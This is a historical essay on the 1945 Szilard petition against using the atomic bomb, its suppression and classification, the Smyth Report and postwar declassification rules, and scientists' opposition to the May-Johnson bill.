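Szilard had already tried to reach the President. In March 1945 he wrote a memorandum on the dangers of the bomb after the war, and Albert Einstein wrote to Roosevelt asking him to see Szilard. Roosevelt died with Einstein's letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then took the memorandum to Byrnes, accompanied by Urey and Walter Bartky, an assistant director of the Chicago laboratory. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Byrnes refused to share it with Truman. Szilard recalled that Byrnes thought the bomb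 would make the Russians "more manageable" in Eastern Europe.

After the Franck Report failed, Szilard turned to a petition. Gest's *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* quotes his recollection that the Army suddenly banned telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos, from which he concluded that a test of the bomb was near. He no longer expected to dissuade the government from bombing Japanese cities, but he wanted scientists to oppose it openly on moral grounds.

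The first version of the petition, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), is dated 3 July. It asked Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". Szilard called the bombs a means for "the ruthless annihilation of cities" and compared American air raids on Japan with the German raids on England that Americans had condemned. Fifty-nine people at the laboratory signed this version.

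Szilard rewrote the petition to win more support, and the final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), is dated 17 July. He dropped the comparison with Germany and warned instead that American cities would face "sudden annihilation" if rival powers acquired the bomb without controls. He also argued that America's lead brought an "obligation of restraint". He weakened the request, asking that the United States not use the bomb unless it had made its surrender terms public in detail and Japan had refused them. In that case, Truman should decide for himself in light of the moral responsibilities involved.

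The published list has 70 names, including Szilard's, although he gave the number as 67. The signers ranged from Wigner and Bartky to technicians and junior chemists. Only two of the seven members of the Franck committee, Szilard and Nickson, signed, so the petition came largely from a different group. Some who had argued for a demonstration on strategic grounds may not have wanted to make the moral case.

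On 4 July Szilard sent the first version of the petition to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In his letter, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he conceded that the petition had little chance of influencing events, but he thought it important for scientists to put their opposition on record. He wrote that Americans blamed individual Germans for not protesting against their government's acts, even though protest would have put those Germans' lives and liberty at risk. The scientists, he added, risked only the displeasure of their superiors. He thought secrecy added to their duty. Because the public did not know that the country faced a choice, the people who had worked on the bomb "alone are in a position to form an opinion".

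### Oak Ridge and Los Alamos

Wigner brought a copy of the Szilard petition from Chicago to Oak Ridge, where scientists wrote their own text. At least 67 of them asked the government to describe and demonstrate the weapon's power, and to give Japan time to consider the consequences of fighting on, before using it "without restriction". Another 18 scientists signed a variant dated 13 July that set three conditions for bombing cities: an offer of surrender terms that allowed Japan to develop peacefully, convincing warnings, and shared responsibility with the allies. Gest, a young chemist who signed at Oak Ridge, later counted the signatures in the National Archives and arrived at about 152 signers, including those in Chicago.

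Military officers stopped the petition at Oak Ridge, saying it revealed that a usable bomb was close. They had a reasonable security argument, since the text referred to "the atomic bombs at our disposal". But most of its readers had made the materials for the bomb, and Szilard had sent his covering letters under a "Secret" stamp.

Some at Oak Ridge took the opposite side. In a counter-petition to the laboratory's administration, which survives among Szilard's papers, they asked whether American blood should keep flowing when the means of a quick victory was available, and urged, "let us use this weapon -- now!" They also complained that Szilard had endangered the project's security by getting his petition past the administration.

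The petition did not circulate at Los Alamos. Gest found that Oppenheimer had persuaded Teller not to pass it round, though popular accounts say that Oppenheimer banned it. Teller later said Oppenheimer told him that scientists had "no business to meddle in political pressure of that kind" and knew too little about it. Oppenheimer had signed the Panel's advice on the same political question a few weeks before. Teller claimed to be ashamed of having given way, but the historian Martin Sherwin, whom Gest cites, saw evidence that Teller had agreed with Oppenheimer all along.

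The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History points out that compartmentalization limited the number of possible signers, because workers who did not know they were making a bomb could have no view on whether to drop it.

Groves was meanwhile looking for evidence against Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* reproduces his letter of that date to Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's science adviser, who had once employed Szilard at Oxford. Groves asked what the two had discussed in Washington in May 1943 and wrote that Szilard had not shown "wholehearted cooperation in the maintenance of security". If Szilard had mentioned anything secret, Groves might have been able to charge him under the Espionage Act. Cherwell replied on 12 July that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness". Szilard had complained about compartmentalization and worried about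 the future of the world, but he had refused to answer a question about work that began in Cherwell's laboratory.

Groves's letter to Cherwell is sometimes described as a response to the petition. This is possible, since the petition's first draft was a day old when he wrote, but he had been trying to act against Szilard since 1942 and may not have needed a new reason.

### The Chicago poll

While the petition was circulating, Arthur Compton had Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, ask its scientists privately how the government should use the bomb. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, explained that he gave the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to their group members one at a time. Each voter put the number of their preferred option in an envelope. About two-thirds of the academic staff voted, excluding two units. The surviving text dates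 the vote to "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July was a Wednesday.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way to bring about surrender with the fewest American losses | 23 | 15% |
| "Give a military demonstration in Japan", then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Hold an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then give another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
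| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both sides claimed the result supported them. In his memoirs, Nichols combined the first two groups and concluded that 61 per cent of the scientists favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. In 1960, *U.S. News & World Report* combined the second and third groups and got 72 per cent for a demonstration before full use.

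Both sums include the same 69 people, and the dispute is about what they thought a "military demonstration in Japan" meant. It could mean a deadly attack on a military base or an explosion that the armed forces staged over empty ground. The words "before full use" suggest something less than the destruction of a city, but Daniels did not define them. A safer reading is that 83 per cent wanted some kind of demonstration before full use or instead of it. The Interim Committee's plan for an attack without warning on a target surrounded by buildings came closest to the first option, which 15 per cent chose.

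The poll did not measure support for the petition either, because none of the options mentioned publishing the surrender terms, Szilard's main condition. The voters were also choosing between military plans without knowing about the invasion or the intercepted cables.

### From Szilard to the secret file

Szilard wanted the petition to go straight to Truman, but colleagues pressed him to use official channels, and Groves insisted on them. On 19 July he handed it to Arthur Compton. UC San Diego Library's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) includes the classified-mail receipt for a petition from "67 scientists". Szilard asked that only the person authorised to open the President's mail open the envelope.

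He later said the petition went to the War Department on 24 July, which may be when Compton passed it to Nichols. On 25 July Nichols forwarded it to Groves with the other petitions and the poll results. In his covering letter he recommended sending the papers on to the President "with the proper comments". He thought this example would help confine scientists with political ideas to "proper channels". He also told Groves that the papers together generally supported the existing plans, citing the 15 and 46 per cent from the poll and leaving out the other results.

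Groves kept the papers for a week. The *Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945*, which he drafted, has the same date as Nichols's letter. This written order for the atomic attacks allowed the Air Forces to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. On 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima, Groves's office delivered the petition to Stimson's office.

Stimson's assistant George Harrison put the petition in the secret file. In May 1946 Captain Gordon Arneson of the War Department recorded why nobody had sent it to the White House. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question, that scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and that Truman was out of the country. Several accounts, including Gest's, add that Stimson was still in Europe on 1 August, but Gest says elsewhere that he returned on 30 July, and Arneson mentioned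 only Truman's absence. There is no record that Stimson read the petition.

Some of this delay was ordinary. Papers for the President normally passed through several offices, which may be all that explains Compton's five days. Groves's week is harder to excuse. He could communicate quickly with his superiors when he wanted to, and after the test of 16 July he wrote the absent Stimson a long account, *The Commanding General, Manhattan District Project (Groves) to the Secretary of War* (1945). No document shows that he held the petition until it was too late, but he knew the bombing schedule. Arneson's memorandum shows that officials in Stimson's office decided not to pass the petition to the President, although the scientists had addressed it to him.

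Arneson's second reason was also weak. The Panel had replied to the Franck Report in June, before Szilard wrote the petition, and had never considered his proposal to publish the surrender terms first.

In his story "My Trial as a War Criminal", Szilard later joked about having agreed to send the petition through official channels. In the story, Russian occupiers try him for his part in Hiroshima. He offers the petition in his defence, but the prosecutor has it struck from the record because Szilard should have known better than to give it to the head of the project.

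### Whether prompt delivery would have mattered

If a courier had taken the petition to Potsdam on 19 July, Truman could have read it before the order of 25 July. By then he had had the Interim Committee's recommendation for six weeks. His adviser Clark Clifford wrote that Truman told him he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough after so terrible a war. Clifford was recalling this long afterwards, and he also wrote that no one had ever presented Truman with the full argument for a demonstration.

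Bohr and Bard did reach the leaders, but neither changed the policy. Both had far more standing than the petition's 70 signers, most of whom Truman had never heard of. In 1944 Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to consider sharing nuclear knowledge with other countries, including the Soviet Union, to prepare for international control. Churchill angrily rejected the idea, and in September the two leaders signed a note against it. Bard, who had dissented from the Interim Committee's advice to attack without warning, saw Truman in the summer of 1945 and argued that the Navy's blockade had made an invasion unnecessary. Truman assured him that he had given the invasion careful thought.

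Later events also arguably met the petition's main condition. On 26 July the United States, Britain and China publicly declared their terms for Japan's surrender, including a promise that Japanese soldiers could return to peaceful lives, and Japan's government did not accept them. Truman could have replied that he had done what the signers asked, but they could have answered that the declaration mentioned neither the atomic bomb nor the emperor's future, so Japan did not know exactly what it was refusing.

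A meeting between Franck and Stimson in June might have had a better chance, because it would have come eight weeks before Hiroshima. Byers argues that there was time to attempt a demonstration before the invasion planned for 1 November. The government's Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would probably have surrendered by that date even without the bomb, an invasion or Soviet entry into the war. The survey was written with hindsight, however, and doesn't show what Stimson would have believed in June. He had already heard the objections to a demonstration from his own committee, and he would soon hear them again from four of the country's leading physicists.

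Prompt delivery would therefore probably not have saved Hiroshima. Gest, who signed the petition and deplored its treatment, never seriously believed that it could do more than influence the choice of targets. Szilard told his colleagues much the same in his covering letter. He asked them to go on record, which the Army could still prevent after the war by keeping the petition secret.

### Keeping the documents secret after the war

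On 11 August 1945 Szilard told the Army's office in Chicago that he would no longer treat the petition as classified. He would feel free to release it, without the signers' names, unless an officer pointed out a military secret in the text by half past five on 13 August. He offered to clear the release with the White House himself. He later told Robert Hutchins, the chancellor of the University of Chicago, that the Manhattan District, the project's Army headquarters, had approved the decision.

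On 18 August Szilard sent the petition to the journal *Science* for publication once the White House had no objection. A week later he telegraphed that he could not release it. An officer had telephoned to say that Groves wanted the text marked "Secret" again, and Szilard asked for the reasons in writing. As he remembered it, the reply was three pages long and also stamped "Secret". The officer could not say what Groves was thinking, but he assumed that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project, which might have slowed the work.

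The Army also threatened Szilard's job. In a letter of 28 August it claimed that publishing the petition would violate his contract with the university. Szilard complained to Hutchins that the Army's definition of "Secret" included information that might injure "the prestige of any governmental activity". Congress had adopted a very different definition in the Espionage Act. Szilard did not object to secrecy in technical matters and had even opposed the Army's release of technical information about the bomb. He accepted that scientists might need to stay silent while the government negotiated international control, but he wanted their silence to be voluntary.

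The Franck Report was published sooner, with cuts. Rabinowitch asked the Army to declassify it in January 1946, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which he had helped found, printed it in May. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, compared the published version with the original and a list of eight changes the Army required. Some of these changes had a technical purpose. The censor removed references to thorium, whose world supply Groves was secretly trying to control. He also changed a phrase about weapons "a million times more destructive" than rocket bombs to "a thousand times", probably to avoid hinting at the hydrogen bomb.

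Other deletions were political, and none of the affected passages could have helped anyone build a bomb. The censor cut a sentence on the "fateful importance" of how the United States first revealed the bomb, and one warning that surprise use might destroy all hope of an international agreement. A passage against leaving the decision to "military tacticians alone" was reworded to refer more politely to considerations of military tactics. In 2014 Wellerstein also managed to read a line that someone had crossed out in ink and typed over. It expressed the fear that early, unannounced use might lead other nations to see America "as a nascent Germany" (he was unsure only of the word "nascent").

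The Army also kept track of the petition's signers. According to Gene Dannen's notes to Szilard's petition, the file contains two undated lists, probably from late 1945 and late 1946, that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and, for many of them, give the date they left the project. Dannen infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. That is possible, but most of the signers were in Chicago only temporarily, so many would have left after the war anyway. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that few signers kept working on weapons, because many could not get clearances and others objected to the work. It gives no figures and does not show that anyone was refused a clearance because of the petition.

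By the summer of 1946 the case for withholding the petition was weakening. The *Bulletin* had mentioned it when introducing the Franck Report. The pacifist A. J. Muste, who wanted it published, wrote to the *Bulletin* that a general at the War Department now seemed to leave the decision to the signers. The text still stayed classified. In February 1947 Stimson defended the bombing in *Harper's Magazine*, quoting the Panel's finding that there was "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", but did not mention the petition. The Atomic Energy Commission cancelled the classification of Szilard's own copy on 23 July 1957, and Gest dates the petition's declassification to September 1958.

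## The Smyth Report as the limit of public discussion

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki and six days before Szilard sent his petition to *Science*, the War Department published a technical history of the atomic bomb, soon known as the Smyth Report. Its author, Henry DeWolf Smyth, chaired the physics department at Princeton and had worked on the project. The Smyth Report gave the public a general account of how the United States had made the bomb, and it set the limit of what the people who had made it could discuss publicly.

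### Why Groves wanted a book

In his short 1962 memoir, *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, Smyth recalled discussing a public report with Arthur Compton and Conant in the autumn of 1943. Bush and Conant took up the idea, and in March 1944 Groves commissioned Smyth to write the report. Smyth found it curious that people who wanted to release as much as possible and people who wanted to release as little as possible both supported the plan.

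Bush and Conant wanted an informed public. Smyth wrote in the report's preface, reproduced in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Smyth Report*, that citizens were ultimately responsible for national policy and could not judge it wisely without the facts. He addressed the book to engineers and scientists who could explain the bomb to everyone else. In the closing chapter, excerpted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Smyth Report* (2011), he wrote that questions about the bomb's future "should be debated by the people".

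Groves wanted Smyth's report to set the limit of public discussion. About 500,000 people had worked on the project, according to Wellerstein's *The Smyth Report* (2017), and Groves feared a steady trickle of leaks if nobody told them what was still secret. He had already tried a total ban on local press coverage of Hanford and found that reporters who were told nothing investigated on their own, while a small official story usually satisfied them. He also asked Smyth to name more people in the book, because scientists and contractors who felt slighted might give away secrets while claiming credit.

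In his foreword to the Smyth Report, Groves wrote that it contained all the scientific information the government could release without harming national security. He warned that anyone "disclosing or securing additional information by any means whatsoever without authorization" faced "severe penalties under the Espionage Act". A chemist who had worked at Oak Ridge could therefore discuss a subject if the report described it, but otherwise had to assume it was still secret.

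A list of permitted subjects suited the Army better than a list of forbidden ones would have. As John Manley explained in *Physics Today* in November 1950, nobody can define exactly what must stay secret without giving some of it away.

Groves was soon using the Smyth Report in this way. On 15 September 1945 he wrote to Hutchins about a conference the University of Chicago was planning, in a letter now copied among Szilard's papers. Scientists, officials and other citizens would discuss the problems raised by new weapons, as Smyth had urged. "The limits of discussion are the Smyth Report and other authorized public releases," Groves wrote, so even the best-informed participants were to say nothing beyond what had been officially released. He also objected to speculation, however wild, because a university that had helped to develop the bomb was sponsoring the meeting.

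### The rules for what could go in

Smyth originally meant to write a complete history and cut the secrets afterwards. Groves then had him and Tolman draw up written rules, which Conant approved. The earliest written set that Wellerstein cites dates from 21 May 1945. Quist, in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, gives the text, which comes to this:

1. The information was important for understanding the project as a whole, or was of real scientific interest and likely to help American scientists; *and*
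2. competent scientists already knew it, or could work it out from existing knowledge and the fact that the project had succeeded; *or*
3. it had no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs, or a small group could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

The rules defined a small group as 15 people, no more than five of them senior.

As worded, the rules let Smyth include useful information that scientists already knew, even if it had a bearing on making bombs, because "or" joins the second group of tests to the third. Wellerstein summarises the rules this way, but Quist reads them as requiring an item to pass one test in each of the three groups. On either reading, Smyth had to leave out how to construct a bomb.

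Tolman checked the final draft paragraph by paragraph. As late as 31 July, someone tightened the disclosure rules by changing their wording from facts that scientists "can" deduce to facts that they "will surely" deduce.

### The decision to publish

While Smyth was writing, nobody knew whether the government would release his work. Opponents thought it gave away too much and would help the Soviet Union. The British were also reluctant but agreed under pressure, and James Chadwick, who led their scientists on the project, approved the release.

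Some critics thought Groves was keeping the wrong information secret. He withheld details but was willing to reveal which methods of making bomb material had worked, since he expected newspapers to find that out. The critics argued that the general picture would help a country starting its own project most, and that it would discover the details as it went along.

Truman settled the matter on 9 August, the day of the Nagasaki bombing. Bush recalled in his memoirs that he, Stimson, Groves, Conant, Byrnes and Harrison presented the arguments for and against. Truman looked at the ceiling, said he regretted having to make such decisions, told them to release the report and ended the meeting.

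The Army printed about 1,000 copies of the report, and journalists received theirs on 11 August, a day before the official publication date. Smyth's planned title, *Atomic Bombs*, was so revealing that officials intended to rubber-stamp it on the copies at the last moment. In the rush they stamped almost none, so the book went out under its long subtitle. Princeton University Press published a more polished edition in September as *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*.

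### What Smyth left out

The chapter on Los Alamos lost the most material. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, traced the cuts through Smyth's letters to Oppenheimer. In April 1945 Smyth reported that all discussion of ordnance, the engineering of the weapon itself, had to be removed, while the nuclear physics could stay. Groves also wanted to remove the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, because an average scientist in a college laboratory could not have rediscovered them without materials that were unavailable.

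Oppenheimer disliked the draft and sent back a list of corrections. Many concerned implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb, in which explosives squeeze a core of plutonium until it can sustain an explosive chain reaction. None of this appeared in the published book, though Smyth warned readers at the start of the chapter that security prevented him from discussing much of the work.

Other gaps in the report were harder to see. It gave two paragraphs to Hanford, which had consumed a fifth of the project's resources. The chapter on gaseous diffusion, a method of separating uranium-235 by passing a uranium gas through porous barriers, leaves out details that a layman would not know to look for. Smyth did not explain how to make the barriers or mention that engineers had coated the equipment with nickel to stop the gas from corroding it.

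None of the Smyth Report's thirteen chapters is about the decision to use the bomb. Smyth dated his preface 1 July 1945, before the first test, so he could hardly have given a full account. But the omission mattered to anyone who treated the report as the limit of what they could say. For example, a Chicago scientist who wanted to tell a newspaper about the Franck Report could not point to a page that covered it.

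The cuts also affected who got the credit. Rebecca Press Schwartz, in a 2008 Princeton dissertation that Wellerstein discusses, argued that the book made the bomb look like the work of physicists. She attributed this to Smyth being a physicist with a physicist's idea of interesting science, and to censors considering basic physics safer to release than chemistry or engineering. She thought later historians inherited this bias. Smyth received angry letters from chemists and metallurgists for years.

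Wellerstein agrees with her but thinks readers have underrated the first reason. Physicists had started the project and held many of its top posts, and they saw fission as central to it. Yet in August 1944 the physics divisions at Los Alamos had only about 20 per cent of the staff, while chemistry had 22 per cent and engineering and ordnance had 28 per cent. The historian Jimena Canales proposed in 2017 that officials had played down chemistry to keep the public from associating the bomb with poison gas. Wellerstein found no document supporting this, and most of the evidence that officials worried about such a comparison dates from after Smyth had finished writing.

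### Soviet readers

In the first edition, Smyth described poisoning, in which some of a reactor's fission products absorb neutrons and weaken the chain reaction. He wrote that an unforeseen effect of this kind had very nearly prevented the Hanford reactors from working. Groves had regarded this as a borderline secret, and the Princeton edition omitted that sentence.

Soviet publishers quickly brought out a Russian translation, apparently based on the Princeton edition. But when the American physicist Arnold Kramish examined it in 1948, he found the missing sentence in it, word for word. He concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had compared the editions closely. The translators may simply have used the British edition of 1945, where a reader who later checked several copies also found the sentence. Either way, the deletion had not kept the sentence from Soviet readers, and it showed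 anyone who compared the texts what the Americans wanted to hide.

The Russian edition circulated widely enough for Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn to read a copy in a labour camp and lecture on it to fellow prisoners in Moscow.

It is much harder to say how far the book helped the Soviet bomb project. In *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, the physicist Frank von Hippel writes that other countries found it useful for teaching but had to work out the details themselves. He says Soviet designers got the Nagasaki design from Fuchs and Hall. Smyth thought nobody could separate his book's effect from the spies'. He believed neither mattered much compared with knowing that a bomb was possible, which Hiroshima had already revealed. He had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but scientists in Chicago had said much the same in 1945. Time's *International Heads Up* quotes their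 statement that the greatest secret was "the fact that it was possible to develop it successfully".

### The Pennsylvania physicists

*A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) recounts how nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania tried to show, in the autumn of 1945, that there was no secret to keep about the atomic bomb. They had worked on radar during the war, so they had never promised to stay silent about the bomb.

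William Stephens, an assistant professor of physics, led the group of five faculty members and four graduate students. None was an expert on the subjects they chose. They read the Smyth Report and the pre-war literature on fission, then gave seminars on reactors, plutonium chemistry and the bomb, going beyond Smyth wherever they could. Early in 1946 they compiled their notes into a book, *Nuclear Fission and Atomic Energy*. The head of their department wrote in the introduction that any physicist, whether American, Russian or Chinese, could have learned the same things from published work.

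Chapter 11, based on a lecture by Park Miller, covered the bomb. Smyth had mentioned only the "obvious method" of shooting one piece of material at another in a gun. Miller's chapter explained how to calculate a critical mass and described a second method, a "spherically symmetrical implosion" that would compress the core. The government kept the idea of implosion secret until 1951.

Under the rules for the Smyth Report, a fact could count as safe to release if 15 people, five of them senior, could discover it in a year at a college laboratory. The Pennsylvania group was smaller, had five faculty members and came up with implosion in a few months of seminars. By that test the idea could have counted as safe, although a separate rule barred disclosures about bomb construction. The group was still far from a weapon and acknowledged that its estimates of critical mass depended on precise measurements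 it did not have.

Their publisher, McGraw-Hill, consulted two experts, who warned that the War Department would probably consider parts of the book classified. The physicists denounced censorship at a press conference but then agreed to send the manuscript to the War Department. Groves's office passed it to the project's new Declassification Office, which had never handled work by outsiders.

Manley and Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, reviewed the difficult chapters. They saw that the government could not tell uncleared authors which sentences to cut without confirming that those sentences were right. Bradbury urged the War Department to say only that the document did not involve project work.

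Groves intervened. In July 1946 William Hutchinson, who ran the Declassification Office, went to Philadelphia twice and accused Stephens and his colleagues of having seen secret reports. He asked how else they could know the rate of plutonium production or the word "implosion". Stephens replied that the rate came from Bohr, whom *The New York Times* had quoted, and that the word was in the dictionary. Hutchinson was satisfied with a promise to rewrite the section, but Groves insisted on removing it. The authors would get a letter of approval if they agreed, but their publisher would get a letter of objection if they refused.

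The authors gave in, asking only that Groves state in writing that nobody suspected them of wrongdoing. He declined in October, saying he had not made "any imputations".

The Atomic Energy Commission inherited the case in January 1947, along with a new law that seemed to cover even ideas from outside the government. William Parsons, a naval officer who had been in charge of the bomb on the Hiroshima flight, had heard about the book over drinks with members of the physics department. He suspected that the authors had tested their guesses on former Los Alamos staff, which he called "a most effective and unfair form of spying", though he offered no proof. An FBI agent asked Stephens to list from memory who had received the 30 or 40 copies of the original manuscript.

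The book came out in late 1948, and chapter 11 stopped abruptly before the discussion of bomb design. By then the book looked out of date, and hardly anyone noticed it. That year Robert Vought, one of the graduate students, had to defend his part in it at his clearance hearing, where Stephens was a witness.

The group had shown that outsiders could rediscover an important secret, but readers never learned this because the group agreed to cut the pages containing the proof. In 1946 Groves had little legal power over its members. He got his way because they had asked for his opinion and because a publisher was unlikely to ignore a letter of objection from the War Department.

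### The Tolman committee

The guides that Manley and Bradbury used came from a committee of project scientists. Truman had ordered that no new information be released after the Smyth Report, and Wellerstein thinks Groves was content to wait for Congress to pass a law that would hand the problem to someone else. By the end of October 1945, Groves could see that the law would take time. Scientists wanted more freedom, and contractors were pressing the Army to declassify their wartime reports. On 2 November he appointed Tolman to lead a Committee on Declassification, whose other members were Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Urey, Arthur Compton, Robert Bacher and Frank Spedding.

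The committee reported on 17 November. Its members did not believe concealing scientific information could contribute to national security in the long term. They accepted that there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but warned that it would weaken the country "disastrously" in perhaps twenty years.

They then listed reasons for and against release. The reasons for release were that the information would advance science or technology, that outsiders already largely knew it, or that outsiders could easily obtain it through theory or minor experiments. The reasons against were that release would harm military security, the American position in international talks, or patents. The committee considered adding "information that cannot be kept secret" as a reason for release but decided against it.

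It sorted the project's subjects into three classes:

| Class | Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I | Release at once | Medical research, general instruments, elementary theory of chain reactions |
| II | Release when international conditions allow | Nuclear properties of critical isotopes, theories of weapon efficiency |
| III | Keep secret until the threat of atomic war recedes | Weapon design, production figures, stockpiles |

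Truman and the Secretary of War approved the policy, and the first declassification guide appeared on 30 March 1946. Because a complete guide would have given readers an overall picture of the project, the committee recommended compartmentalizing it as well, so that each reviewer would see only the relevant part.

A document went to the director of the laboratory that had produced it, then to a scientific reviewer, then to the Declassification Office. At first the Army refused to release anything that the guide did not specifically list as unclassified, much as Groves had treated the Smyth Report. Scientists successfully argued to Nichols that the guide was meant to leave details to the reviewers' judgment. By the end of 1946 the office had declassified about 500 documents, a total that many outside scientists dismissed as insignificant, according to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*.

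Class III included facts that the public would need in order to debate nuclear policy, such as how many bombs the country had. The committee left decisions about releasing these facts to the President and Congress. Manley wrote in 1950 that it was still unclear how anyone could get such information considered for release. When Senator Brien McMahon, the sponsor of the Atomic Energy Act, proposed discussing whether to publish the size of the stockpile, a remark from the President quickly put an end to the idea.

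## The scientists' campaign against the May-Johnson bill

In October 1945, Congress seemed close to passing the law that Groves was waiting for. On October 3, Truman asked it to settle who would control atomic energy in peacetime. Andrew May of Kentucky and Edwin Johnson of Colorado, Democrats on the House and Senate military affairs committees, sponsored a bill that War Department lawyers had drafted. Scientists who had worked under the Army's secrecy rules during the war organised against it, and by the end of the year it had little chance of passing.

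### The War Department's bill

The May-Johnson bill grew out of the Interim Committee's draft legislation. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, the underlying plans came from Bush's wartime research office, and two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, changed them substantially. Accounts differ on whether federal agencies approved the draft. *The Manhattan Project* says the affected agencies approved it before Truman endorsed it. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* reports that it went to Congress without approval from the Bureau of the Budget or any other agency.

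The bill proposed a commission with sweeping powers over atomic energy. Its members would work part-time and could include military officers. A full-time Administrator and Deputy Administrator would run the programme. Both were supposed to be civilians, but the bill allowed exceptions, which critics saw as a way to let the military in. Groves thought that part-time posts would attract more eminent people, but commissioners who met only occasionally would probably leave most decisions to the Administrator.

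The commission could also have enforced strict secrecy. Anyone who broke its security rules would have faced up to ten years in prison and a fine, which *The Manhattan Project* gives as $100,000 and the American Physical Society (APS) as $10,000.

May's House Military Affairs Committee held its first hearing six days after Truman's message. The published record, *Atomic energy, hearings, 79th Congress, 1st session, on H. R. 4280* (1945), covers only two days, 9 and 18 October, in 141 pages. Groves, Bush and Conant testified that the commission needed its broad powers and that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic energy.

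### Why the laboratory leaders supported it

Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence considered the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had misgivings. They had advised the Interim Committee as members of its Scientific Panel and had worked for years with Bush and Conant, who were now recommending the bill. They were also used to giving advice in private. In August 1945 Oppenheimer had told Stimson's assistant, Harrison, that scientists preferred not to work on a "superbomb", the future hydrogen bomb, unless the government ordered it as national policy. Harrison passed this on to Byrnes, who was unmoved, according to a memorandum by Harrison cited in Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Eight*.

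There was also a reasonable case for passing an imperfect bill. An open letter of 8 November, printed in the California Institute of Technology magazine Engineering and Science Monthly (1945), accepted that the bill might need "substantial modification" but said this should not delay "prompt and decisive action". The letter's main concern was international cooperation, and the United States could hardly negotiate with other countries about atomic energy while it had no settled policy at home.

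Oppenheimer supported the bill only half-heartedly, Time reported that autumn. He told Congress that some secrecy was obviously necessary, but that the bill's idea of total control should not become the "pattern for the future". He called scientists' gossip "the lifeblood of physics", and he had run Los Alamos on that principle.

Many of the staff at Chicago and Oak Ridge opposed the bill outright. They had accepted military control of research during the war but expected to exchange information freely again once it was over. TIME reported that they thought the bill reflected an Army view of the atom as primarily a weapon. They also had less reason than Oppenheimer to trust private channels, because the Chicago scientists had sent a report and a petition to Washington that summer and received no answer to either.

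### Breaking the silence

For two months after Hiroshima, the scientists said little in public. In December 1945, Szilard wrote in *The Nation* that the War Department had asked them to exercise "the greatest possible reserve". *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding 2004), an undergraduate thesis on the atomic scientists' movement, attributes the request to Groves and suggests that laboratory leaders such as Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton passed it on.

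In a letter that Szilard kept, Nichols wrote more bluntly that the end of the fighting did not change the limits on what people could disclose, and that the Espionage Act still applied. He said that "loose talk and speculation" by present and former members of the project endangered the nation and "must be controlled". Controlling speculation went well beyond protecting secrets, since a scientist could speculate about the future of atomic weapons without revealing any.

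In practice the Army's request lapsed when the bill appeared. The text before Congress was public, so anyone could criticise it without disclosing classified information. The scientists had already begun to organise. A recollection published by Indiana University dates the association at Oak Ridge's Clinton Laboratories to 1944 or early 1945, although Drueding places the founding of such groups after Hiroshima. Staff at Los Alamos had formed an association on 30 August, and there was another in Chicago.

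By 31 October people from every major Manhattan Project laboratory had met in Washington and founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists. The Army had spent years restricting contact between these laboratories, but their staff could now meet and agree on a common position as long as they discussed only policy.

Most of the scientists in the movement were young. Of 23 delegates at the federation's Washington office in November, Drueding counts only six aged 35 or over. Urey and Condon were among the movement's best-known leaders, but Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence, Conant and Arthur Compton stayed out. Drueding thinks these absences are more revealing than the membership, because the government already listened to the men who stayed out.

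The federation had a small office and worked with sympathetic civic groups. Scientists met senators, wrote to Congress and newspapers, and spoke in lecture halls and on the radio. One petition reportedly had more than a hundred signatures at Clinton Laboratories alone. In November, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard, M.I.T. Scientists Stress Dangers of Secrecy* (1945), 515 scientists who had done war research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called for international control and warned of "the terrible consequences of an armament race".

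The Chicago group started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December, giving the movement its own journal. *One World or None*, a collection of essays, followed in 1946, and Drueding considers it the movement's greatest educational effort. Einstein chaired a separate committee to raise money.

Time's *The Atomic Age* reported that a few scientists "even talked of violating the Army's security regulations to force a showdown". It also described the House committee as flooded with protests and already overhauling the bill. The committee's members could not agree, and their report on the revised version, *Atomic energy act of 1945* (1945), included additional minority views. Truman withdrew his support as opposition grew, and the scientists did not need a showdown.

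### What they could argue without secrets

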